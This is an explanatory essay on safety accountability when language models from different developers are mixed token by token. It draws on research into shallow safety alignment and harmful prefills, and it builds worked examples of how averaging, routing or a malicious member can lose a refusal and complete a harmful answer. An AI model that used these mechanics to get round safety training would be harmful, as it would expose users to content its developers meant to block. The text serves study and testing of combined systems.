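# Safety accountability when one output mixes models from different developers token by token

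## How several models can write one text

In a mixed system, two or more language models jointly determine the tokens of one output. A token is the word or part of a word that a language model produces at each step. The models may come from different companies, and each company will usually have trained its own model to follow a safety policy, meaning the company's intentions about which requests the model should refuse and which it should handle with care. When several models contribute to every word, it is unclear whether any one developer's policy still holds and who is responsible if the text does harm. The answers depend largely on how the models are combined.

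### One token at a time

A tokenizer is the component that splits text into tokens, and each developer usually has its own. With a common one, according to Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2024), in *Looking back at speculative decoding*, the sentence "One small step for man, one giant leap for mankind" comes to 12 tokens, and a model has to run 12 times to write it. Each run takes in all the text so far and puts out a raw score for every token in the model's vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function then turns them into probabilities that add up to one. If $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, its probability is

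$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Only the gaps between logits matter, and they count exponentially: a token whose logit lies 5 below another's has about 1/148 of its probability.

At each step, a language model produces a next-token distribution, which gives the probability of each possible next token. In Leviathan and colleagues' example, a model might give "Steven" 70% and "Quentin" 30% after the words "The most well known movie director is". The software then either draws a token at random with those probabilities or takes the most likely one (greedy decoding). As Xiao and Zhu (2025) describe in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, the software appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until a stopping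 point. The probability of a whole reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, $\prod_i p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$, where $y_{<i}$ is the reply before token $y_i$.

The token appended at each step of this loop can come from a different model, because a model computes its next-token distribution from the preceding text, regardless of who or what wrote it.

### Two models behind every word

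Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether two pills are safe to take together. The chatbot runs Model A from one developer and Model B from another, averages their next-token distributions with equal weights, and always takes the likeliest token. With invented probabilities for the two leading candidates at each step, the reply could come about like this:

| Reply so far | Model A | Model B | Average | Token added |
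|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | Yes 60%, Ask 40% | Yes 10%, Ask 90% | Yes 35%, Ask 65% | Ask |
| Ask | a 90%, your 10% | a 40%, your 60% | a 65%, your 35% | a |
| Ask a | doctor 70%, pharmacist 30% | doctor 20%, pharmacist 80% | doctor 45%, pharmacist 55% | pharmacist |
| Ask a pharmacist | first 80%, full stop 20% | first 30%, full stop 70% | first 55%, full stop 45% | first |

On its own, neither model would have written "Ask a pharmacist first". Model A would have opened with "Yes", and Model B would have followed "Ask" with "your". From the second row onwards, Model A is also continuing a sentence whose first word it had ranked second. *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models*, a survey of the field by Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), includes feedback in its definition of combining models "during inference": the system adds each combined piece to the preceding text and feeds the whole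 back into all the models.

Other ways of using several models divide the work more clearly. *When One LLM Drools, Multi-LLM Collaboration Rules* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2025) sorts methods by how much access they need to each model. With only an ordinary programming interface (API), a router can send the whole question to whichever model suits it best, and that model writes the whole answer. Models can also exchange finished messages, for instance by debating or correcting one another's drafts. One model writes each message, and a log of the exchange would show which. At the other extreme, engineers can merge the weights (the numbers a model learned in training) of several models into a single new model, which produces its own distribution. The mixed systems discussed here work at what Feng and colleagues call the logit level, where the models stay separate and all contribute to each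 next-token prediction.

The methods at that level fall into four families:

- Averaging and routing. The system blends the members' probabilities (probability averaging) or their logits (logit averaging), or it picks one member at each step to write the next token (token-level routing). Routing is the limiting case of a weighted average, with all the weight on one model for that step.
- Adding and subtracting logits. Proxy-tuning, for example, steers a large model by adding the logit difference between a small tuned model and its untuned version.
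- Guidance by a safety-trained model, known as an anchor model, whose probabilities influence which tokens a less safe model produces.
- Verification or agreement. One model proposes tokens and another accepts or rejects them, or the system keeps only tokens on which the members agree.

Some methods fit more than one of these categories. CDS, a method in Chen and colleagues' survey, uses a classifier to decide at each step whether to call an unaligned model, for its factual knowledge, or an aligned one (a model with safety training), for its safety and ability to follow instructions. CDS works by routing, but part of its purpose is guidance. FusionRoute blurs the categories further. *Token-Level LLM Collaboration via FusionRoute* (early 2026) describes a router that selects among the models and also contributes its own logits, so the router helps generate the text too.

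### Who stands behind the text

The developers trained and released the member models. The integrator combines them, chooses the rule and the weights, and offers the result to others. A hosting company may run the models on its machines, and the user supplies the request. One company can fill several of these roles, and an integrator can be one person with downloaded models.

In the pill example, the first accountability question is whose safety policy governs the output. Suppose Developer B trained its model to send medical questions to a professional, and Developer A trained its model to answer them directly. At equal weights, "Ask" leads "Yes" by 65 to 35. If the integrator gives Model A 90% of the weight, "Yes" leads by 55 to 45, so the advice reverses even though neither developer has changed its model.

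The parties differ in how much they can find out about what went wrong. The user sees only a short sentence, not the percentages behind it. The integrator's software handles every distribution, so the integrator could record them all if it thought to. A developer whose downloaded model runs on somebody else's machines sees nothing. Whoever can find out what went wrong is not necessarily the one who must answer for the harm, legally or otherwise. A developer can try to shift blame by objecting that it never approved the combination, and an integrator by objecting that it trained none of the models.

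### Why the opening words matter

In many models, refusing a harmful request depends heavily on the first few tokens of the reply. In a mixed system, a different model may generate those tokens.

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) use the term "shallow safety alignment" for the tendency of safety training to change a model's distribution mainly over its first few output tokens. They tested two small open-weight models, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B, on a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions. The safety-trained Llama began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases. The researchers then took the untuned versions, which had received no safety training, and started their replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". This opening alone reproduced most of the visible effect of safety training. The share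 of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma.

A harmful opening can also lead a safety-trained model to continue with a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues had a jailbroken version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo (one whose safety training no longer held) write harmful answers, then gave the first tokens of those answers to the safety-trained Llama and Gemma models to continue. As the number of supplied tokens grew, the share of harmful completions rose quickly from near zero to over 50%. Each resulting text came from two developers' models, with a single handover between them. Because the openings were harmful by design, the 50% figure does not estimate the rate for mixed systems in general. Still, it suggests that a safety-trained model can lose much of its effect if another model writes the opening. The 2.1% figure suggests that a safety-trained model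 that controls only the opening may be enough to make an unsafe model refuse.

Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to safety training. People who write example answers rarely start a harmful one and then break off to refuse. Later, training rewards the model for its own replies, but a model that always opens with a refusal almost never gets partway into a harmful answer, so this stage has few such answers to correct.

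How far this holds for newer models is less clear. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models' alignment as shallow, though it cites the 2024 work for the point. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a Huawei study of 32 open models and 8 commercial ones, found a continuing safety risk in services that let users set the start of a reply. On the other side, *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports how often models avoided continuing a misaligned course of action already under way: about 94% of the time for GPT-5.2 and 92% for Claude 4.5 Haiku, against 58% for the older Claude 3 Haiku. Release date predicted the result better than size did. (Continuing a misaligned action is not the same test as answering a harmful request, so these figures don't directly update the 2024 ones.)

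Safety training also doesn't have to be shallow. The training method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training did between positions 20 and 100 of a reply, averaged over three models. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signals of harm grow clearer as a harmful answer goes on. These signals barely register at ordinary tokens, but they show up when researchers insert the special markers that normally open an assistant's turn. So a member's safety behaviour may or may not survive a bad opening by another model, depending on how the member's developer trained it, and an integrator would have to test each member to know.

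### Where such systems run

Speculative decoding is a routine kind of multi-model generation. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and a larger target model checks them together, accepting or rejecting them by a probabilistic rule that keeps the output distribution exactly as the target alone would have produced it. In principle, then, the draft model affects the speed of generation but not the wording. Leviathan and colleagues, who introduced the technique at Google in 2022, measured speedups of roughly two to three times, and Google uses it for the AI Overviews in its search engine. Liu, Yu and colleagues, in *Speculative Decoding*, describe it as widely used in real workloads. It is also built into vLLM, a widely deployed program for serving models. According to vLLM's documentation, *Speculative Decoding*, the output is unchanged up to the limits of numerical precision.

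Both models in such a pair also tend to come from one developer. The original method needs a draft model with the same vocabulary as the target, so Liu and colleagues paired Meta's models with Meta's and Alibaba's Qwen models with Qwen. The example in vLLM's *Draft Models* is also a Qwen pair. Draft heads, which are small prediction layers trained separately and attached to a finished model, are a partial exception because they can come from a party other than the target's developer. LMSYS's *From research to production* (2025) describes how Google's cloud service Vertex AI trains and serves such heads for open-source models, at 2–5% of the target's size. NVIDIA's *Speculative Decoding with vLLM* gives instructions for running Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with a draft head.

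The documented products that combine rival companies' models work on finished messages. In OpenRouter's *Fusion*, a panel of models answers the user's prompt in parallel and a judge model writes the final text from their responses. *OneAnswerAI compares AI models for answers* (Foroudian, November 2026) describes a mobile app, OneAnswerAI, that similarly fuses answers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models. According to a report by the vendor F5, summarised in International Business Times' *The AI World Keeps Shifting* (2026), 52% of organisations chain or orchestrate several models, but that figure does not measure token-level mixing. A news search found no commercial product that blends different developers' models token by token. This is weak evidence that none exists, because a company could run one behind an ordinary chat window without telling anybody.

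Research on the technique is active. Chen and colleagues list fifteen token-level methods, nearly all meant to improve task performance rather than safety. *MoCo* (2026), a toolkit for research on model collaboration, includes ready-made versions of averaging and logit subtraction. In *FutureBridge* (2026), a small model writes most of a chain of reasoning. At points determined by a fixed policy, a selector picks one token from the top candidates of the small model and a large one.

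Two practical obstacles help explain the gap between research and commercial use. Models with different tokenizers don't share a list of tokens to average over, and interfaces that return only text don't provide the scores these methods need. *Among Us* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), which studies systems of models "trained by different parties", acknowledges that methods requiring a shared tokenizer or architecture may be less feasible or popular in real use. Its own experiments illustrate the problem, since the benign models in its main pool are five fine-tuned copies of a single 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, standing in for models from five separate developers.

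## Making different tokenizers and chat formats work together

Models from different developers usually choose from different lists of tokens, although the pill example assumed a shared list. According to *Determine-Then-Ensemble* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2024), Meta's Llama 3 has 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary, Alibaba's Qwen2 has 151,646, and the two share 109,566. Even a shared token usually has a different number in each list, so adding the two sets of probabilities entry by entry would give meaningless results. *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual solution, which is to map each model's distribution onto one unified vocabulary before averaging.

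Chat formats differ too. A chat template is the set of special markers that shows a model where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. Each developer trains its model on its own markers and chooses its own end-of-text token, which the model produces to end a reply.

### One word, two tokenizers

Yao and colleagues use the name "James" to show what can go wrong. One tokenizer has a single token for it, while another splits it into "Jam" and "es". Suppose two models have to name the king of England in 1616, and each of them favours James over John by 60 to 40 (the numbers are invented). If the software counts a missing token as zero, the average looks like this:

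| Candidate | Model A | Model B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| James | 60% | 0% (no such token) | 30% |
| Jam | 0% | 60% | 30% |
| John | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Together, the models answer "John", although either model alone would have answered "James", because support for the right answer is split between two ways of writing the same word.

### Matching the candidates

*Breaking the Ceiling of the LLM Community* (Yu, Kuo and colleagues, 2024) accepts this risk in its method, GaC. Before generation starts, GaC merges the models' vocabularies into a union, which has 170,336 entries for Llama 3 and Qwen2. For each model, it also builds a table of zeros and ones that maps the model's tokens to their places in the union. At every step, it uses these tables to place each model's probabilities in the union, averages them and picks a token. Each model's tokenizer then converts the text of that token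 into the model's own tokens, and the loop continues until an end-of-text token or a length limit.

Yu and colleagues argued that integrators could usually ignore differences in how tokenizers split words. They ran 5,000 common English words through the tokenizers of several popular models, and every pair of models split more than 90% of the words identically. They also found that combining Qwen2-72B with Llama-3-70B gave an average score of 71.1 over five benchmarks, compared with 68.3 for the better of the two models alone.

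UniTE, which Yao and colleagues proposed, repairs the "James" problem and does far less work per step. It takes only the ten likeliest tokens from each model and merges them into one short list. Each model then has to supply a probability for every candidate on the list:

- If the candidate is among the model's own top ten, its probability stands.
- If the candidate is in the model's vocabulary but outside its top ten, the software looks up the probability.
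- If the model has no such token, its tokenizer splits the candidate into pieces, and the software uses the probability of the first piece.

By the last rule, "James" receives Model B's 60% for "Jam". This match is only approximate, because some of that 60% could belong to other words that start with "Jam", such as "Jamaica". The published algorithm then rescales each model's numbers with the softmax function before averaging, which gives James 39%, John 32% and Jam 29%, so the right name wins. For Llama 3 and Qwen2, UniTE handles about 14 candidates per step instead of 170,336.

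### Predicting bytes instead of tokens

A cleaner solution is to drop tokens. Computers store all text as bytes, each with one of only 256 possible values, and an ordinary English letter takes up one byte. If every member predicted the next byte, they would all share a vocabulary. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents ByteSampler, which converts finished models to predict bytes without retraining them.

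Suppose the text so far is "hypot". The software lists every token sequence the model's tokenizer could produce for a text beginning with those letters, including sequences whose last token runs past the "t". It uses the model to compute the probability of each sequence, then adds up the probabilities of sequences that have the same byte after "hypot". For example, a sequence that continues into "hypothesis" counts towards "h", and one that continues into "hypotenuse" counts towards "e". Rescaling the sums to add up to one gives the next-byte distribution. The list stays short because the tokenizer can split all but the last few bytes in only one way.

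Hayase and colleagues averaged the next-byte distributions of three small models, Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo2-1B and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. The combination beat the three models' average score on all seven tasks and the best single model on five, though two of those five leads were under one percentage point. These were base models without chat training, so there were no chat templates to reconcile. The same conversion to next-byte distributions also allowed proxy-tuning across models from two developers.

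The conversion preserves a model's distribution except for any probability it assigns to token sequences its tokenizer would never produce. It also slows generation. English text averages about 4.5 characters per token with OLMo2's tokenizer, so a system that works byte by byte needs four or five steps where a normal one needs one. The method requires byte-pair encoding tokenizers, which most current models have. *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* describes an intermediate option, which is to convert each model to a smaller vocabulary that could consist of the tokens all members share.

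### Why long answers go wrong

Matching the candidates at one step doesn't guarantee that every model can continue from the result. In an example from Hayase and colleagues, OLMo2-1B gives the single token " world" a probability of about 3% after "Hello". After "Hello wor", the probability of "ld" is only about 0.05%, some 60 times lower, even though the extra letters should make "world" more likely. The model's training text always had " world" as one token, so it never included "wor" followed by "ld" as separate tokens.

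A mixed system can create such fragments itself whenever it picks a token that another member would never have used there. Yun, Ki and colleagues (2025), in *When to Ensemble*, studied the damage with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters: InternLM3, Qwen2.5 and EXAONE 3.5. Only 40% to 60% of common English words came out identically in any two of their tokenizers, on the same list of 5,000 words that Yu and colleagues had used. The 90% figure therefore depends on which models one picks. (Yun and colleagues also found a pair, Qwen2 and Llama 3.1, that agreed on more than 99%.)

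In one example, the average selects "So" as the start of "Sofia". This is an unnatural break for a model that has "Sofia" as a single token. It corrupts the model's next-token distribution, and the model produces a stray character, "Ã". All the models then continue from text containing that character, and the error can repeat until the output is a string of junk.

UniTE's effect on accuracy depended on the length of the answer. When the models answered multiple-choice questions directly, UniTE roughly matched or slightly beat the best single model. When they reasoned step by step, it usually did worse. On 500 maths problems, the InternLM3 and Qwen2.5 pair scored 59.6%, against 74.8% for InternLM3 alone. Yao and colleagues had concluded that differences in vocabulary size hardly matter, but this doesn't seem to hold for long answers from models that split words differently.

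Yun and colleagues' remedy, SAFE, combines the models only at selected steps. The best model drafts five tokens. The other models convert the draft into their own tokens and check it in one pass. If the draft spells "Incorrect" as "Inc", "orr" and "ect" while another model has it as one token, the software won't combine anything until the word is complete. It also leaves a token alone if all the checking models rank it first, or if its average probability exceeds one half. At the first remaining position, it replaces the drafted token with the winner of the average, and the drafter carries on from there. Averaged over five benchmarks, the scores were:

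| Models combined | Best single model | UniTE at every token | UniTE at steps chosen by SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3 and Qwen2.5 | 82.9 | 75.1 | 84.2 |
| Qwen2.5 and EXAONE 3.5 | 81.4 | 62.9 | 83.6 |
| InternLM3 and EXAONE 3.5 | 82.9 | 80.3 | 83.1 |
| All three | 82.9 | 81.2 | 84.6 |

The loss from combining at every token ranged from under 2 points to more than 18, so an integrator can't infer from one pair of models how another will behave. With SAFE, the combined models outscored their best member while combining on fewer than 20% of tokens, and on about 5% in maths. *AdaFuse* (2026) also combines selectively, letting the model continue without combining when its confidence is high.

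Tokenizer differences don't fully explain why combining models can reduce accuracy. Qwen2 and Llama 3.1 split text almost identically, yet they lost about 6 points on grade-school maths when UniTE combined them at every token. Differences in style may contribute. Yao and colleagues noticed that Llama 3 tended to give a bare answer where Qwen2 wrote a full sentence, so the models' top candidates for the first two tokens overlapped little, and averaging them flattened the distribution.

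### Who starts and who stops

Token-level routing avoids averaging, but it still hands half-finished text from one model to another. BACo, from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, switches between a base model and the aligned version of the same model to make its writing more varied. Its two pairs are Llama-3-8B and OLMo2-7B with their own chat versions, so both members always come from one developer. Wang and colleagues still ran into mismatches around punctuation, special tokens and rare words, and they had to add several rules:

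- The system may switch models only at the end of a word. Otherwise it can produce malformed words and broken punctuation.
- The aligned model always writes the first token. The two models disagree most at the start, and a poor start can spoil the whole reply.
- The system accepts an end-of-text token only if the aligned model ranks it first. Without this rule, the aligned model may stop too early after taking over unfamiliar text. The base model can fall into repetition or long lists.

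Each model also receives the conversation in its own format, with the default chat template for the aligned model and a plain template for the base model.

Under the published algorithm's ending rule, the aligned model can block an ending but can't force one. If the router picks the base model, the base model can keep writing past the point where the aligned model would have stopped. That may be acceptable in a story, but it is more worrying after a refusal, because whatever follows comes from a model without safety training.

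### How a refusal can get lost

Evaluations of GaC, UniTE and SAFE tested knowledge and reasoning, while those of BACo mainly tested the variety and quality of its writing. The measured damage is therefore garbled text and wrong answers. The same faults could also remove a refusal. This is an inference, but the same arithmetic applies to refusals.

If "James" in the table above were "Sorry", "Jam" were "Sor" and "John" were "Sure", both models would favour refusing by 60 to 40, but the plain average would open with "Sure". A safety-trained model might then continue with a harmful answer, as Qi and colleagues' experiments with supplied openings suggest. UniTE's first-piece rule would fix this case, but it wouldn't help if one developer's model refused with "I can't" and the other's with "Sorry", because matching tokens can't pool the probabilities of different words.

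A stop signal can be lost in the same way. Suppose both models have just finished a refusal, and each gives 60% to its own end-of-text token and 40% to "However". If the union vocabulary lists the two end tokens separately, they get 30% each, and the reply continues with "However". Passing one model's end marker to the other as text can also fail, because the second model's tokenizer may split it into ordinary letters and punctuation. Byte-level prediction doesn't solve this by itself, since an end marker isn't part of the visible text. The integrator has to write a rule that treats all the models' end tokens as one.

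A wrong chat template could weaken a member model's safety before it generates any tokens. If an integrator wraps the conversation in one developer's markers and sends it to every member, the other members may never receive their own turn-opening markers, where *Any-Depth Alignment* found harm signals. How much this matters in a mixed system is unknown.

When the "Sorry" or the stop signal was lost, both members computed the right distribution, but the combined text was still wrong. The fault lies in the integrator's vocabulary mapping or stopping rule. Neither developer could have found it by testing its own model, but the integrator can find it by sending the same harmful requests to each member alone, in that member's own format, and then to the combination. If every member refuses and the combination complies, the cause is in how the integrator joined them. The wrong template is also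 the integrator's mistake, unless a developer published incorrect instructions for its own format.

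## Averaging models or switching between them at each token

A mixed system can answer a harmful request that each of its models would refuse on its own, even when their vocabularies, templates and stop signals match. The risk depends on whether the system averages probabilities, averages logits or switches between models, and on what determines the switches.

### Random switching is averaging

Suppose member model $i$ gives the next token $y$ the probability $p_i(y)$, and the integrator gives that member a weight $w_i$, with all the weights adding up to one. Probability averaging draws the next token from

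$$P(y) = \sum_i w_i \, p_i(y)$$

Averaging normally means running every member at every step, but Fu and colleagues proved that running one member per step is enough. Their method picks member $i$ with probability $w_i$ and draws the token from that member's distribution alone. The chance of picking member $i$ and then drawing $y$ from it is $w_i \, p_i(y)$. Adding this up over all members gives the formula above.

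In the pill example, if the software draws tokens at random instead of taking the most likely one, averaging gives "Yes" a 35% chance of being the first word. Tossing a coin to pick a model also gives 35%, which is half of Model A's 60% plus half of Model B's 10%. The two methods also match at every later step, so whole replies have the same probabilities under both.

Averaging is therefore the simplest kind of token-level routing, one in which the choice of model doesn't depend on the text. On grade-school maths, a pair of small Qwen models scored 83.1% with ordinary averaging and 83.0% with random picking. Across the combinations that Fu and colleagues timed, random picking was 1.78 to 2.68 times as fast as running the members one after another. (A newly picked member first has to read whatever the others have written since its last turn, but it can do that in one pass.)

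The equivalence complicates accountability. Nobody could tell the two systems apart by their output, but a log of the random picks links each token to exactly one model, while under averaging every model has a share in every token.

It also holds only when the software draws tokens at random. With greedy decoding, the averaged pill system always opens with "Ask", but if the software picked a model by coin toss and took that model's most likely token, half the replies would open with "Yes".

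### Two safe models that are unsafe together

In a hypothetical case, a harmful answer takes two steps, starting it and continuing past the first words. Model A always refuses to start, but it would continue a harmful text that another model had begun. Model B always starts the answer and then always refuses to continue.

| Chance of going along with the request | Model A | Model B | Equal mix at each token |
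|---|---|---|---|
| Step one: start | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Step two: continue | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Complete answer | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Neither model ever completes the answer alone. If the system mixes them equally at each token, it completes the answer with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If it instead uses a single coin toss to choose which model writes the whole answer, the probability is 0.

A general rule covers the one-coin arrangement. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, show that a whole-answer mixture has an expected accuracy equal to the weighted average of its members' accuracies, so it can't beat its best member. The same algebra works for harmful answers. If $p_i(H)$ is the chance that member $i$ alone gives a harmful answer, then

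$$P(H) = \sum_i w_i \, p_i(H) \le \max_i p_i(H)$$

and the mixture is never more harmful than its worst member. Chan and colleagues describe token-level averaging as a biased approximation of this mixture, and the bound doesn't carry over to it.

The extra harm comes from switching models partway through the answer. If a coin toss picks the model at each of the two steps, there are four equally likely sequences: AA, BB, AB and BA. Choosing one model for the whole answer allows only AA and BB, which both end in a refusal. Choosing a model at each token adds AB, which also ends in a refusal, and BA, which always completes the harmful answer.

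Unequal weights reduce the risk but don't remove it. If Model A has weight $w$, the probability of a complete answer is $w(1-w)$, which is highest, at 25%, when the weights are equal and is still 9% when one model has 90% of the weight.

How long each model remains able to refuse matters more. If Model B refused at every step after the first, a harmful answer of ten tokens would need one coin toss for B followed by nine in a row for A, a chance of about 0.1%. Two models that both refused at the opening words would also be safe together. The bad case arises only when each model refuses at a single point and those points differ. Model A resembles the models in Qi and colleagues' tests, whose refusals depended heavily on the opening words. Model B is closer to a model trained to break off a harmful answer, but it does so only at one particular moment, which is less realistic. The 25% figure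 therefore illustrates what can happen and isn't an estimate for real pairs.

Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely option, can make things worse. Suppose Model A refuses with probability 60% at step one and continues with probability 90% at step two, while Model B starts the harmful answer with probability 90% at step one and refuses with probability 60% at step two. Under greedy decoding, each model alone refuses every time. But averaging their probabilities gives a 65% chance of complying at each step, so the mixed system completes the harmful answer every time.

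### Averaging logits

Logit averaging gives strong disapproval more force. A model's logits are the logarithms of its probabilities plus a constant that is the same for every token, so averaging logits amounts to multiplying probabilities:

$$P(y) = \frac{\prod_i p_i(y)^{w_i}}{\sum_u \prod_i p_i(u)^{w_i}}$$

Suppose the only options are to refuse or to comply, and two equally weighted models comply with probabilities 0.01 and 0.90. Averaging their probabilities gives a 0.455 probability of complying. Averaging their logits gives complying a score of $\sqrt{0.01 \times 0.90} \approx 0.095$ and refusing a score of $\sqrt{0.99 \times 0.10} \approx 0.315$. Rescaling these scores to add up to one gives a probability of complying of about 0.23. If the cautious model instead complied with probability 0.0001, the probability average would fall only to 0.450, but the logit average would fall to 0.03.

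Multiplying the models' probabilities lets any member veto a token by giving it zero probability, because the combined probability is then also zero. Chan and colleagues call multiplication "consensus-seeking" for this reason. But real models hardly ever give exactly zero, and a low probability from one member penalizes refusals as well as harmful answers. If one member complies with probability 0.01 and the other with probability 0.99, logit averaging gives 0.5, as probability averaging does. So if the models in the constructed case were 99% certain at each step instead of fully certain, logit averaging would still complete the harmful answer about 25% of the time. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly argues that no component inside a single model has an unconditional veto, because a token with a low product can still be the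 most likely if the other tokens' products are lower.

The arithmetic is also the same whether or not the request is harmful. If one member wrongly refuses a harmless question with probability 0.99 and the other answers it with probability 0.90, the user gets an answer 23% of the time, compared with about 45% under probability averaging. The method that more strongly suppresses harmful answers therefore also causes more over-refusal (refusing harmless requests).

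When there are more than two options, logit averaging can raise the probability of one that neither model favors. Suppose Model A gives "Sorry" 98.9% and "Sure" 0.1%, Model B gives them the reverse, and both give the neutral opening "Well" 1%. Under probability averaging, "Well" stays at 1%. Under logit averaging, it rises to about 14%, because each of the other two openings has a very low probability in one of the models.

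Chan and colleagues found this preference for bland wording in a small experiment with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. To get people who were both physicists and authors, they multiplied the next-token distributions from two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", at each step. Compared with multiplying the probabilities of complete answers, this token-level method gave too much weight to "a great guy." and too little to "Carl Sagan." As a check, they scored the answers with a prompt that asked directly for someone who was both. Those scores correlated at 0.96 with the whole-answer products and at 0.09 with the token-level products, and the second correlation was not statistically significant.

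This suggests that averaging logits could sometimes open a response with a phrase to which neither model gives a low probability. A model whose refusals depend on the opening words might then fail to refuse. This is an inference, because the experiment included no harmful requests, and a model could easily still refuse after opening with "Well".

Chan and colleagues propose sequential Monte Carlo as a remedy. The software writes several candidate texts in parallel (ten in most of their experiments), tracks how well each fits the intended whole-answer combination, and replaces poor candidates with copies of better ones. Using more candidates brings the result closer to that combination. In their tests on small Llama, Qwen and Phi models, multiplying probabilities or taking the lowest one was generally more accurate than averaging them.

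They didn't test refusals, but if we replace certainty with 99% in the constructed case, multiplying whole-answer probabilities cuts the chance of the harmful answer from about 25% to about 8%. That is a large improvement, but each model alone would give the answer only 1% of the time.

### Routers that learn when to switch

In the constructed case, a router that picks models at random completes the harmful answer a quarter of the time. A router that chooses based on the text could complete it every time by picking B and then A, or never by picking A first, depending on how it was trained. Training that rewards complete, helpful-looking answers without penalizing harmful ones would favor picking B and then A.

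The case for learned routing rests on the same property. An appendix to *Token-Level LLM Collaboration via FusionRoute* describes two experts (specialised models). One writes the right tokens for the first third of an answer, and the other does so for the rest. Alone, the first earns one third of the available score and the second earns two thirds, but switching between them at the right moment earns all of it. A handover can produce text that no member would write alone, whether a better proof or a harmful answer.

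However, a router that only chooses among experts can't produce the right next token if none of them would. The FusionRoute paper proves that such a router can't guarantee a nearly optimal answer even when some sequence of choices would lead to one. The proof constructs a family of tasks that give the router identical information during the first half of the answer. In each task, only one sequence of choices during that half leads to a good second half, and no expert can recover from any other sequence. With $n$ experts and an answer of $T$ tokens, there are $n^{T/2}$ possible sequences for the first half, so any router will almost certainly miss the right one in at least one task and lose about half the achievable score there.

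FusionRoute gets around this because its router, itself a language model, also contributes to the text. At each step the router scores the experts, and the software selects the one with the highest score. The software then combines the router's own next-token distribution with the selected expert's by adding their log-probabilities:

$$\log p_{\text{final}}(y) = \log p_{\text{router}}(y) + \log p_{\text{expert}}(y) + \text{constant}$$

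Training has two phases. In the first, the router learns from example answers to predict text and to favour experts that predict the next token well. The choice of expert is trained only at tokens where the experts disagree, since a comma that all of them predict doesn't show which is better. In the second phase, the router learns from pairs of better and worse answers, while the experts stay fixed. Training pushes the router harder where the expert alone poorly separates the better answer from the worse one, so the router's corrections concentrate there.

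The experiments used two sets of three experts for maths, coding and following instructions. One set consisted of 8-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and the other of 2-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. Average scores over five benchmarks were:

| System | Llama set | Gemma set |
|---|---|---|
| Best single expert | 51.2 | 39.8 |
| Router that only chooses | 52.2 | 38.4 |
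| Router that chooses and adds its own logits | 56.6 | 42.6 |
| One model fine-tuned on the same data | 53.6 | 39.4 |

Most of the gain came from the added logits. Without them, choosing between models scored one point above the best expert in the Llama set and more than one point below the best expert in the Gemma set.

Every token in a FusionRoute system therefore has two sources, the selected expert and the router, and the integrator trains the router. The router can override an expert's refusal. If the expert refuses with probability 99% and the router complies with probability 90%, the combination complies only about 8% of the time, because adding logits produces gaps twice as large as averaging them would. If the router complies with probability 99.9%, the combination complies about 91% of the time. A router with safety training could also refuse when the expert would comply. None of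 the five benchmarks tests safety, so it is unknown which would happen in practice.

In the published examples, the instruction-following expert more often wrote words such as "Let's" and "So" on general questions, while the maths and coding experts mainly handled mathematical reasoning. If the same division held for harmful requests, the instruction-following expert would usually write the opening words, on which many refusals depend, and its safety policy would matter most. But this is a guess from a handful of harmless examples.

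### Adding a malicious member

Real integrators also have to consider members that aren't safe at all. In the *Among Us* experiments, Yang and colleagues added one malicious model to their pool of five fine-tuned Qwen copies and compared the results with and without it. The benign copies had trained on different kinds of data, such as maths problems, Python code or general conversation. Yang and colleagues made the malicious models from the same Qwen model in four ways:

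- Prompting. Instructions told the model to be harmful and deceitful and to give wrong answers from time to time.
- Activation steering. The software added a fixed vector to the model's internal activations to push it towards bad answers.
- Supervised fine-tuning. The model trained on wrong or unsafe answers, including insecure code and faulty maths.
- Reinforcement learning. The model trained with a reversed reward signal, so that worse answers earned more.

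They tested eight ways of combining models on ten benchmarks. Two of these work token by token. One averages over the models. The other, contrastive combination, takes the best-performing model's logits and adds one fifth of the difference between them and the worst-performing model's logits. Of the malicious models, they used only those made by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (RL) with these two methods.

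The scores below are percentages. CocoNot tests whether a model declines requests it should decline, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions about safety.

| Test | Qwen alone | Average, benign | with fine-tuned attacker | with RL attacker | Contrastive, benign | with fine-tuned attacker | with RL attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CocoNot (safety) | 53.1 | 49.9 | 48.3 | 45.4 | 51.9 | 52.1 | 55.6 |
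| SafetyBench (safety) | 74.9 | 73.2 | 76.0 | 78.8 | 44.0 | 63.3 | 69.9 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 33.1 | 59.6 | 68.4 | 61.3 | 56.5 | 37.1 | 22.0 |
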